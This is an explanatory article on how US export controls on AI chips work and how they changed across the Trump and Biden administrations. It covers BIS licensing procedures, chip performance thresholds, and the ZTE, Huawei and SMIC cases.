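# How changes of government shift US export controls on AI chips

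## How US chip export controls work and who can change them

US export controls on AI chips are federal rules that determine which foreign buyers may receive the most powerful AI processors, and on what terms. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them, along with controls on other goods that have both civilian and military uses. Its basic tool is the license requirement, which bars companies from sending certain items to certain places or buyers, or for certain uses, without BIS permission. The controls mainly target China, although a rule issued in January 2025 would have required licenses to export AI chips to almost every country.

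US policy on chip exports has changed direction several times since 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Donald Trump's first administration mostly restricted named Chinese companies, Joe Biden's added controls on whole classes of chips and the machines that make them, and Trump's second has both tightened and loosened the controls it inherited. Elections and the law each explain some of these changes. The law gives the president several ways to impose controls, and they differ greatly in how quickly a successor, or the same president a few months later, can reverse them.

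### Why AI chips, and how US rules reach Taiwan

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications, usually run in parallel on thousands of specialized processors. Nvidia, a California company, designs most of these processors. Two of its chips have been at the center of the disputes since 2025, the H200 and the H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

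The case for controlling AI chips is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted such chips in October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which commercial advances feed the armed forces. A revision a year later, also titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), adds that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. Because chips are not themselves weapons, the argument depends on what a buyer might train on them and who might later use the result. If Chinese commercial and military work are hard to separate, screening out military buyers is not enough, and the control has to cover the whole country.

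Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes nearly all of Nvidia's advanced chips, and US law applies to them even if they are shipped to Shanghai without entering the United States. A foreign-made item falls under US export rules if it contains more than a minimal share of US content, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The foreign direct product rule also extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools. The version that Congress applied to Iran in 2024, now in the U.S. Code, covers an item if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product.

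The rule reaches very widely because nearly every advanced chip factory outside China uses American machines and nearly every chip designer uses American design software. The version BIS aimed at the Chinese company Huawei in August 2020 covered tens of billions of dollars' worth of wholly foreign-made goods, according to Mi-Yong Kim, then chair of the committee that settles license disputes, in Bass, Berry & Sims' 2021 article *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. The leverage lasts as long as foreign factories cannot easily replace the American machines.

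### Measuring a chip

The measure BIS uses most to separate restricted chips from ordinary ones is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The rules count one multiply-and-add step as two operations, as engineers do, so the speed on a manufacturer's datasheet can usually be used directly in the formula, provided it does not rely on shortcuts that skip zeros.

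An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

An H20 performs about 296 trillion:

296 × 8 ≈ 2,400 (2,368 before rounding)

By this measure the H200 is between six and seven times as powerful. Multiplying by bit length makes scores comparable across number formats. For example, the H200 processes 16-bit numbers at roughly half the speed of 8-bit numbers, but 990 × 16 gives about the same score of 15,800.

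The main threshold in the 2023 rule is a TPP of 4,800. The H200 has more than three times that, while the H20 falls below it. The rules also consider performance density (TPP divided by chip area) and whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centers, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that has checked more than 900 AI chips against them. The density test is meant to catch small chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

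TPP measures arithmetic but not how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which matters a lot for running a finished model as opposed to training one. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic performance but kept its fast memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) later specified that chips could get a more favorable review for China if they had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the H200 meets both limits.

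### One application, from order to decision

Suppose a US exporter has an order for 1,000 H200s from a cloud company in Shanghai. The exporter files a license application electronically and attaches the purchase order, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires for chips of this class. It also states the shipment's combined total processing performance (TPP), here about 15.8 million. If BIS approves the application, it will generally license no more chips than the order lists.

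Approval depends heavily on the standard of review. China is in country group D:5, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of countries under a US arms embargo. Before January 2026, an application to export H200s to China would have faced a presumption of denial, meaning BIS would refuse it unless there was a strong reason to approve. A rule issued that month made case-by-case review possible, in which BIS decides on the merits of the sale. The exporter would have to certify, among other things, that the sale would not delay orders from American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States would have to test a sample from the shipment. BIS offered case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan would have to be shipped there first to qualify.

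The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, part 750 of its regulations, gives BIS nine days to check a license application and either decide it, ask for more information, or refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite a legal basis, and one that does not answer in time is treated as having no objection.

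If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair, a career official at Commerce, has 14 days to decide. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where political appointees vote within 11 days. If they tie, the Operating Committee chair's decision stands. A department then has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, under the Secretary of Commerce, which also has 11 days to decide. A department head who loses there has five days to appeal to the president. The regulations give BIS a maximum of 90 days for the whole process, by which time it must resolve the case or send it to the president.

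The review clock often stops while officials wait for the exporter's answers, checks on the buyer or assurances from a foreign government. According to Kim, about 1% of applications reach the Operating Committee and 5% to 10% of the committee's decisions are escalated further, so at most about one application in a thousand goes beyond the committee.

Defense considers what a sale would do for a foreign military, Energy looks at nuclear uses, State considers relations with the buyer's country, and Commerce considers the economic cost of a refusal. Kim argued that this arrangement keeps politics out of individual cases, because the chair applies written policy much as a judge would, and officials who dislike a policy are supposed to change the rule rather than make an exception to it. She had run the committee and was defending it against a proposal in Congress that would have let one agency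 dominate it, so her argument deserves some caution. She also conceded that where military use is not obvious, the departments' idea of national security depends partly on "the existing political climate." And when BIS restricted Huawei without stating clearly what it would approve, she found outcomes very hard to predict.

The arrangement, including its deadlines, comes from an executive order that Bill Clinton signed in 1995. In the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, Congress required that appropriate agencies take part in licensing, but only expressed its "sense" that the process should be consistent with that order. A president could therefore replace it with a different process.

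### The legal tools, fastest first

Nearly all of this power comes from one statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* directs the president to control exports, including foreign persons' exports of items under US jurisdiction. The next section gives the Secretary of Commerce sixteen powers, from keeping lists of controlled goods to taking "any other action" that the law does not prohibit. The table lists the main tools in rough order of how quickly a new administration can use or undo them.

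| Tool | Authority | Notice required | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| License decision | ECRA power to grant, suspend and revoke licenses | None to the public | Defense, Energy or State can appeal, up to the president |
| "Is informed" letter | ECRA power to notify a single company | A letter to that company | No outside body has a vote |
| Non-enforcement announcement | No specific ECRA power; general discretion over enforcement | None | In practice, almost no one |
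| Entity List change | ECRA power to list foreign persons | Publication; advance word to two committees of Congress | Member agencies, by vote and appeal |
| Interim final rule | ECRA power to list items and require licenses | Advance word to the same committees; public comment comes afterwards | Other agencies during drafting; Congress only by passing a law |
| Formal rescission | Same as for the rule it repeals | Same as for an interim final rule | Same as for an interim final rule |
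| Statute | Congress's power over foreign commerce | The ordinary legislative process | Either chamber, or the president by a veto that Congress fails to override |

License decisions are the first thing a new administration can change, because they need no new rule. It can approve applications the old one refused, or let applications wait. It can also cancel licenses its predecessor granted, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice. Refusals are easier to reverse than approvals, however. BIS can undo a refusal the next day, and it can order back a shipment still in transit, but it has no good way to retrieve chips already running in a foreign data center.

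BIS can use an "is informed" letter to impose a license requirement on one company immediately, without publishing a rule. In 2025, it sent these letters to the makers of electronic design automation software, which engineers use to lay out chips, telling them they needed licenses to sell in China. The Congressional Research Service reported that BIS dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. The same administration imposed and lifted the control within months, so the reversal was not caused by a change of government.

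The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can quickly announce in a press release that it will not enforce a rule, but this is the least durable of these tools because the rule stays in the regulations. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 regulation that sorted countries into three tiers of access to chips. In August 2026, BIS's application instructions still contained references to that rule's allocations of computing power by country. Exporters have to rely on a statement of intent that a later official could withdraw as easily as it was issued.

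The Entity List names organizations to which exports need a license. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides who goes on it. Adding a name takes a majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so the list tends to grow. Under procedures published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency that disagrees with the committee's decision can appeal through the same process used for license cases, which ends with the president. A president can therefore get a company removed, but must openly decide to overrule or persuade any department that objects. Without such a decision, the company stays on the list.

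Broad changes to the policy require a rule. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and answer them before it takes effect, and then defend it in court. But the U.S. Code exempts ECRA decisions from those procedures and from the usual grounds for judicial review. The government must still tell one Senate committee and one House committee about a proposed amendment in advance and explain it, but the committees don't vote on it. ECRA requires public comment only in the process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies."

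The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore usually issues an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered comments. Companies have complained about this. Commenters on the October 2022 rule told BIS that it was too complex for all but a few specialists and that earlier consultation would have prevented mistakes. BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on the equipment the rule was meant to deny them. That is a fair reason to skip prior comment on a new restriction, but it doesn't apply to a relaxation. BIS also skipped prior comment when it relaxed controls on the H200 in January 2026, and that rule took effect on the day of publication.

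Formally rescinding a rule means issuing another rule. Formal rescission tends to come later because it takes more work. The 2023 revision affected nine classification entries, along with license exceptions and review standards, and lawyers repealing a rule that large have to decide how each provision will read afterwards. Formal rescission is also somewhat more durable, since a successor who wants the old rule back must write and publish it again.

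A new president can change any export control that is not set by statute, and Congress may let the executive branch waive even those that are. The 2024 law that applied the foreign direct product rule to Iran took effect 90 days after enactment and runs for seven years. The Secretary of Commerce can waive its requirements in the national interest after sending four committees a report with the reasons. The chip controls on China rest on regulations and have no comparable protection, though members of Congress have proposed bills to change that.

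Courts are a limited check, both because of the exemption in ECRA and because it is hard to find someone with the legal right to sue. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a chip company may have little interest in challenging the terms of its license, since it could lose the license if it won.

### Going it alone, with allies, or by bargain

The same tools can serve quite different policies, and much of the argument over which policy to choose is about backfill, meaning sales by a foreign supplier that replace those a US supplier is forbidden to make. If backfill is complete, the buyer still gets its chips and the American company loses the revenue. Kim gave this as the standard reason for Commerce to resist a denial. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap left by the 2022 rule. BIS replied that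 it shared the concern about controls that the United States imposes alone.

ECRA requires the Secretary of Commerce to have a process for assessing whether a foreign item is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantity to make a US control ineffective. A Chinese processor might match the H20's specifications while Chinese factories make too few of them to replace the lost imports. The foreign direct product rule also limits substitution, because it can stop a non-American supplier that depends on American tools. It is less effective against a Chinese supplier willing to ignore US law, so the US restricts chipmaking machines as well as chips, since the machines determine how soon China can supply itself. Some of the most important machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, so the US needs their governments' cooperation.

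The widest form of cooperation is multilateral control, a restriction agreed in a standing group of many states. Congress declared in ECRA that such controls "are most effective" and that unilateral ones generally work less well on goods widely available abroad. It instructed the president to seek other governments' cooperation. The main group for goods with both civilian and military uses is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has 42 member states. Members maintain a common list of sensitive items, which each government writes into its own law, and each makes its own licensing decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* describes one update to the list. The members agreed on changes at their December meeting, including a higher performance threshold for computers, and BIS then amended the US list to match.

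Wassenaar works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a change. China and Taiwan are not members. A control that every member accepts covers many suppliers and gives each of them some assurance that competitors face the same limits. It is also hard to undo, because removing an item takes consensus too. But the list changes slowly even in normal times, and since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 there has been little prospect of members agreeing to new controls on technology that matters to Russia or China.

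A few states that supply the critical items can get around the veto in the multilateral regime by aligning their own national rules, as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan did for chipmaking equipment. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a special category for items that several partners already controlled in similar ways but the regime did not, and promised to seek their addition to the regime's list. Where only a handful of countries make a product, an agreement among them can shut off most of the supply. But the United States must bargain with each partner, whose companies give up sales and whose government has its own view of China. Each state also writes its own rule and decides its own licenses, so the controls are less aligned than they appear from Washington, and the Congressional Research Service found that differences persist. If the United States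 later relaxes its controls, the partners' laws do not change with them, but the partners' reasons for keeping those laws may change.

In a bilateral commercial arrangement, Washington grants one country or company access to chips in return for investment, payment, security promises or trade concessions. The arrangement needs no consent from third parties, can be in place within weeks, and can be tailored to the buyer. It also keeps a foreign customer who might have turned to a Chinese supplier on American technology. But it doesn't bind other suppliers, and it gives other buyers a reason to ask for the same terms. Some former US officials object because the United States used to refuse when China tried to trade commercial favors for changes in export controls, and they see these deals as giving up that position. Payment also raises a legal problem, because ECRA bars fees for export licenses.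 The foreign party takes a risk too, since it may build a data center around chips that haven't arrived, under licenses that BIS can revoke without notice.

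## 2018 to 2021: controls on named companies, kept by the next president

Donald Trump's first administration mostly used export controls against individual Chinese companies. BIS banned US exports to ZTE, a maker of phones and network equipment, in 2018. It put Huawei, a larger rival, on the Entity List in 2019 and added SMIC, China's biggest specialist chipmaker, in December 2020. The administration had added 190 people and organizations to the list by May 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces the Addition of Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd* (2019). The Asia Group's *Biden vs. Trump*, a consulting firm's comparison of the two presidents, describes the approach as "transactional" and "event-driven" and says a second Trump term might be more flexible than Biden's.

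The administration lifted the ZTE ban after three months, during trade talks with China. Joe Biden's administration kept the controls on Huawei and SMIC after he took office in January 2021.

### The ZTE ban and the trade talks

ZTE had built and run telephone networks in Iran with American equipment and made hundreds of illegal shipments to North Korea. In March 2017 it admitted 380 violations of the export regulations and settled, paying the US government $892 million. BIS also prepared a denial order, which cuts a company off from all US exports, but suspended it as long as ZTE kept to the terms of the settlement.

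A year later ZTE told BIS that two of its letters had falsely said it disciplined 39 employees involved in the scheme. The company had given employees bonuses instead. On April 15, 2018, BIS activated the denial order for seven years. Euronews' *Trump tells Commerce Department to help Chinese telecom ZTE* (2018) reported that ZTE, which had more than 70,000 employees and depended on American components, had halted its main operations by early May.

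On May 13, Trump (2018) tweeted that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote, adding that the Commerce Department had been given instructions. The message surprised many of his aides, and the departments had not discussed the policy beforehand, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by WBUR (2018). The law firm Thompson Hine (2018) noted that Trump acted against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials. Fortune (2018) quoted Kevin Wolf, who had overseen export licensing under Barack Obama, as saying he was "highly confident" that no president had intervened in a law-enforcement matter like this before.

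China had reportedly refused to continue trade talks until Washington eased the penalties on ZTE, according to Lawfare. Axios' *Trump's trade war* (2018) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were close to a swap in which ZTE would get a reprieve and China would remove tariffs on billions of dollars' worth of American farm goods. The White House press secretary said that Trump merely expected Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to use his independent judgment. The next day Trump tied the case to "the larger trade deal" and his relationship with Xi, in a tweet reproduced in the Alliance for American Manufacturing's *Trump’s Making Some Confusing Moves Regarding China’s ZTE*.

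BIS and ZTE signed a new settlement in June. ZTE had to pay $1 billion within 60 days and put another $400 million in escrow within 90. It replaced its entire board and senior leadership, and it accepted a compliance team that BIS would choose and direct for ten years. BIS lifted the ban on July 13, 89 days after imposing it, but could activate a new, suspended ten-year denial order if ZTE committed further violations.

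Official figures for the penalty differ because they count different things. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) gives a BIS penalty of $1.761 billion, which includes $361 million that ZTE had paid in 2017:

361 + 1,000 + 400 = 1,761

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) adds the new $1.4 billion to the full $892 million from 2017, totaling about $2.3 billion. That total includes $400 million in escrow, which ZTE would lose only if it broke the new terms.

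The published terms place obligations on ZTE but none on the Chinese government, so they don't confirm the reported swap for farm tariffs. Trump's messages are better evidence that he treated the ban as part of a negotiation. On May 16, Trump (2018) wrote that nothing had happened with ZTE "except as it pertains to the larger trade deal."

The ZTE case was an early bargain over an export control, but it differs from later payments for access to chips. ZTE paid a penalty for violations it had admitted, rather than buying a license. The law was also different, because the old export control statute had lapsed in 2001 and BIS was operating under presidential emergency powers. Trump signed ECRA, which bans license fees, a month after the ZTE order ended.

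### Huawei and the chips made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List on May 16, 2019, with a presumption of denial for license applications covering any item under US export rules. Its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites a federal indictment that accused Huawei of illegally supplying banking services to Iran and obstructing the investigation. BIS listed the affiliates, located in 26 countries and territories, because it expected Huawei to use them to get around the control.

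BIS softened the listing within days by issuing a temporary general license. The license allowed some dealings with Huawei to continue, including security updates for its phones, to give customers time to find other suppliers. BIS kept extending the license until August 2020. When the agency asked for comments, all 13 companies and trade groups that replied supported the license, while 12 individual or anonymous commenters criticized it.

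The listing also left a larger gap. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made them. A chip made in Taiwan with little American content could still go to Huawei without a US license, even if the factory used American machines and HiSilicon used American design software.

BIS closed part of that gap on May 15, 2020, with a new foreign direct product rule. A foreign factory needed a license to supply a chip designed by Huawei or a listed affiliate if the factory had made it with certain American equipment and knew it was going to Huawei (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*). Chips already in production got a 120-day grace period.

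Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). TSMC said in its *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) that it had accepted no new Huawei orders since May 15 and did not plan to ship to Huawei after September 14. It had no practical way to avoid the rule. When an analyst asked whether TSMC might build an advanced factory without American technology, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that this would be extremely difficult and that the company wasn't trying. TSMC could absorb the loss of Huawei's orders because other customers were taking up most of the capacity, and it still expected revenue to grow by more than 20% that year.

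The grace period gave Huawei time to stock up on chips before the deadline. On the same call, one analyst expected TSMC to ship to Huawei at elevated levels until then, and another said Chinese companies were stockpiling chips for fear of sanctions.

Huawei could also still buy chips designed by other companies. Fortune (2020) pointed to MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer that also used TSMC's factories and could offer chips nearly as sophisticated as Huawei's own. On August 17, 2020, BIS removed the condition that Huawei had designed the chip, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule* explains. It was now enough that the seller knew the chip would go into a Huawei product, or that a listed Huawei company was a party to the sale. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) also added 38 affiliates, many of them cloud computing businesses,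 and replaced the temporary license with a narrow permanent exception for security work.

The rules stopped TSMC's shipments to Huawei in mid-September, as Caixin's *TSMC Won’t Sell Chips to Huawei in Fourth Quarter* (2020) confirmed. But because they applied to a named customer, a business that the customer sold could fall outside them. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly transferred research teams and technology with it. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

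### The Dutch lithography machine

The administration relied on persuasion to keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which use EUV light to print circuits and allow chipmakers to produce smaller and faster chips. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, for about $150 million.

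US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. At the time, Washington could require a license for many foreign-made products bound for China if American components made up more than 25% of their value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and found its American components fell short of that share, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. US officials then held at least four rounds of talks with Dutch officials. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale in June 2019, and on July 18 Rutte received a US intelligence report at the White House on what China could gain from the machine.

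ASML's license had expired unused on June 30, before that visit, and shortly after the visit the Dutch government decided not to renew it. The White House meeting can therefore have influenced only the decision on renewal. Reuters concluded that the pressure appeared to have worked, which fits the order of events, but the Dutch government would not discuss the case, and its reasons remain unknown. ASML kept selling older machines to China. Biden's officials also pressed the Dutch, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan introduced broader controls on chipmaking equipment.

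### SMIC, after the election

Trump lost the election on November 3, 2020. BIS added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List on December 18, 33 days before Biden's inauguration. It cited China's policy of military-civil fusion and evidence of SMIC's dealings with the Chinese military industry.

The case against SMIC had been building before it was listed, although the timing might suggest an attempt to constrain the next administration. The list's voting rules would have helped such an attempt, because they make a name harder to remove than to add. Thompson Hine's law firm update *BIS Adds 60 Companies to Its Entity List, Including China’s SMIC* (2020) noted that US agencies had been scrutinizing SMIC for months, and the Defense Department had recently named it a "Communist Chinese military company." That label brought SMIC under a November 12 order barring Americans from investing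 in such companies.

The SMIC listing was also fairly mild. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers or below (a label for the most advanced manufacturing processes) and for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) technology. The bureau would review everything else case by case. For 60 of the 77 names in the same rule, the presumption of denial covered all items. Officials could have done the same to SMIC if they had wanted to leave their successors the toughest possible control.

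The word "uniquely" mattered because chipmakers use many of the same machines for older and newer chips, and machines used for both would get the more lenient review. A Commerce official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China’s SMIC* (2020) called the limit a "forward-looking technology redline," since SMIC mainly made older kinds of chips. Like the Huawei listing, this one named a company, but it also set a limit based on the level of technology, as the Biden administration's rules later did for all of China.

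### The 2021 handover, measure by measure

| Measure | What Biden inherited | What his administration did |
|---|---|---|
| ZTE settlement | Ten-year probation from June 2018, with a suspended ban | Left the BIS terms in force |
| Huawei listing | Huawei and 152 affiliates on the Entity List | Kept it |
| Foreign direct product rule for Huawei | The wider version of August 2020 | Kept it, and in 2024 extended the method to more chips and chipmaking equipment |
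| EUV machines | No Dutch license for the sale to China | Kept pressing the Dutch, and negotiated broader equipment controls with them and Japan |
| SMIC listing | A listing one month old | Kept it, and added wider controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022 |
| Ban on investment in military-linked companies | Trump's order of November 2020 | Replaced it in June 2021 with Executive Order 14032, which gave the Treasury charge of the list and still covered Huawei and SMIC |

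In 2021, Biden formally replaced only one of these measures, the investment ban, which is not an export control. In Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025), Dutch prime minister Dick Schoof said that Biden's administration had "pushed very hard" on ASML.

This outcome was less obvious in the first weeks. At her confirmation hearing on January 26, 2021, Biden's nominee for commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised to use tariffs and export limits "to the fullest extent possible" but would not commit to keeping the existing sanctions on Huawei, according to the South China Morning Post's *Joe Biden’s commerce secretary pick backs tariffs and export limits*. The White House press secretary then twice declined to give Biden's position, according to a complaint in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Calls for Hold on Raimondo Confirmation*.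 Three Republican senators wrote to Raimondo to demand that Huawei stay listed, and hinted at political trouble for nominees who disagreed, according to Nextgov's *Republican Senators Question Commerce Nominee’s Commitment to Keep Up Huawei Pressure* (2021).

By February 4 Raimondo had answered the senators' questions in writing. TechCentral's *Biden commerce pick sees no reason to pull Huawei from blacklist* (2021) reported that they had asked about Huawei, ZTE, SMIC and others. In a passage quoted by Air Freight News, she replied that she currently had "no reason to believe" the companies should not be on the list, and that she looked forward to a briefing. A Senate committee approved her nomination by 21 votes to 3, and she took office in early March.

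### Why the controls survived

Suspicion of China in both parties explains much of the continuity. It fits Raimondo's promise to use export limits fully and the administration's later decision to restrict whole classes of chips, which went well beyond the controls it had inherited. It explains less well why she did not give a plain answer about Huawei at her hearing in January 2021. If the new administration had already decided to keep the company on the list, saying so would have spared her a fight.

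Raimondo gave her written answer after Republicans had started to object to that hesitation, but their pressure won only a limited concession. Michael McCaul (2021), in *Raimondo has won confirmation, but the fight to restrict export technology*, wrote that she had become secretary without a clear commitment on Huawei, even though he and 19 House colleagues had asked the Senate to wait for one. After the vote, senators could no longer use her confirmation as leverage, yet Huawei stayed on the list. The Republican objections probably explain why her wording changed between January and February. They may also have discouraged later proposals to remove Huawei, but that is hard to test.

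Slow appointments could explain a quiet first year, although vacancies don't prevent large decisions. Raimondo took office six weeks after Biden, and BIS had no Senate-confirmed under secretary until spring 2022. But an acting assistant secretary had signed both the 2018 order that cut ZTE off from US exports and the later order that restored its access. Once BIS had its new leader, it kept the old listings and imposed much broader controls within about six months.

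A policy review gives officials a similar reason to wait, and Raimondo's request for a briefing suggests that she wanted a review. The main changes after the review were additions to the controls. If the review had been the main reason for keeping the controls, some of them should have been at risk once it ended.

The Entity List's voting rules also favored continuity, because one department's objection could keep Huawei and SMIC listed unless the president overruled it. Listings can last a long time. The rule that added SMIC also removed Ben-Gurion University in Israel, which had been on the list since 1997. ZTE was easier to release because its ban was a denial order, which BIS could end without other departments voting.

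## 2021 to 2024: controls on chips, built with allies

In October 2022, BIS began to restrict exports of AI chips to China based on the chips' performance, regardless of the buyer. The Netherlands and Japan then announced controls on their own exports of chipmaking machines, and BIS tightened its performance criteria a year after the first rule. That first rule was the largest change in the policy up to then, and it came in the middle of a presidency, more than 20 months after Joe Biden took office.

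### Why BIS stopped relying on lists of companies

A list of forbidden customers works only if officials can tell who the customer is. In 2015 Barack Obama's administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end server chips to China's National University of Defense Technology, which builds military supercomputers. The Chinese military got the chips through shell companies, and the university kept building supercomputers, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. Being on the Entity List did not always stop sales either. The Congressional Research Service noted reports that BIS licensed more than $100 billion in exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, a period that covers parts of the Trump and Biden administrations.

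The government's aim also changed. For years Washington had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in important technologies. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, dropped that approach for advanced chips in a speech on September 16, 2022, saying the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in JD Supra's *Export controls on chips to China*). Under the old aim, BIS could let China buy better chips as American ones improved. A fixed performance limit, by contrast, becomes stricter every year because the best chips outside China keep improving.

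Sullivan called the policy "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls on a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. The American Institute of Physics reported him applying the phrase to the chip controls in October 2022, though BNN Bloomberg's *Biden trade curbs helped stop another China shock, Sullivan says* (2024) dates it to a speech he gave in April 2023. The phrase gave no rule for deciding which technologies to control. In October 2024, after BIS had expanded the controls once, Sullivan said of the yard that "we’re not looking to expand it needlessly", according to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024). BIS expanded the controls again within two months of that statement.

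### The October 2022 test and the chips that passed it

The new rule required a license to send a chip to China if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its score on an early version of total processing performance (TPP) had to reach 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

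312 × 16 = 4,992

It also had a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions, as did the newer and much faster H100. Most applications faced a presumption of denial. A new foreign direct product rule extended the requirement to foreign companies' chips.

BIS included link speed as a second condition to avoid restricting chips that are better suited to a single machine, such as a games console, according to CSIS. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so a chip that calculates quickly but communicates slowly is less useful for training than for a single machine.

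Because the controls covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia needed to change only one. It made the A800, a version of the A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and a similar version of the H100 called the H800. Nvidia could sell both to China without a license. BIS later acknowledged that such chips were "nearly comparable" in their ability to train AI models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, and the Nasdaq stock index fell 3.1% in one day after the model's release, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*.

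The same rule was meant to stop China from making equivalent chips itself. American companies needed a license to sell 11 kinds of specialized equipment to anyone in China. The rule was stricter for factories making processors at roughly 16 nanometers or below, working memory at 18 nanometers or below, or storage chips with 128 or more layers. If such a factory was Chinese-owned, it could not expect a license even for ordinary American tools, which less advanced factories could still buy freely. BIS also required "U.S. persons", including citizens and green card holders, to get a license before helping such a factory, even if the equipment was entirely foreign. BIS was more lenient with foreign-owned plants in China, reviewing license applications for them case by case, and it gave South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year authorizations to keep equipping theirs.

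### October 2023: total power, density and more countries

The second rule replaced the two-part test with one based on TPP and performance density (TPP per square millimeter). It sorted data-center chips into two groups.

| Group | TPP | Performance density | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful | 4,800 or more | Any | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Most powerful | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, with a presumption of denial |
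| Less powerful | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Sale possible after advance notice to BIS |
| Less powerful | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Sale possible after advance notice to BIS |

Link speed no longer counted, as the law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out, although BIS told one commenter in the same document that it was keeping that measure. The A800 and H800 now needed licenses because Nvidia had not reduced their computing performance. Chips designed and marketed for other uses, such as gaming, were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800.

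Nvidia announced the H20 for China that November. It is a modified H100, on a piece of silicon of about 814 square millimeters, and has a TPP of 2,368:

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's TPP is just below 2,400 and its density is just below 3.2, so it falls outside all four rows. Nvidia had again designed a chip to fit the rule, but under this test, unlike the earlier one, it had to give up most of the arithmetic performance.

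The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the license requirement for the most powerful chips beyond China and Macau to three country groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for close partners. BIS did this because it had seen credible reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. The added countries included the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Applications for most of the added countries carried a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. This let Washington see and place conditions on sales that it generally expected to allow.

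BIS did not restrict remote access to computing power. A commenter had warned that Chinese users could rent it in other countries. BIS replied that it shared the concern and asked the public for ideas.

### Why Washington moved before its allies

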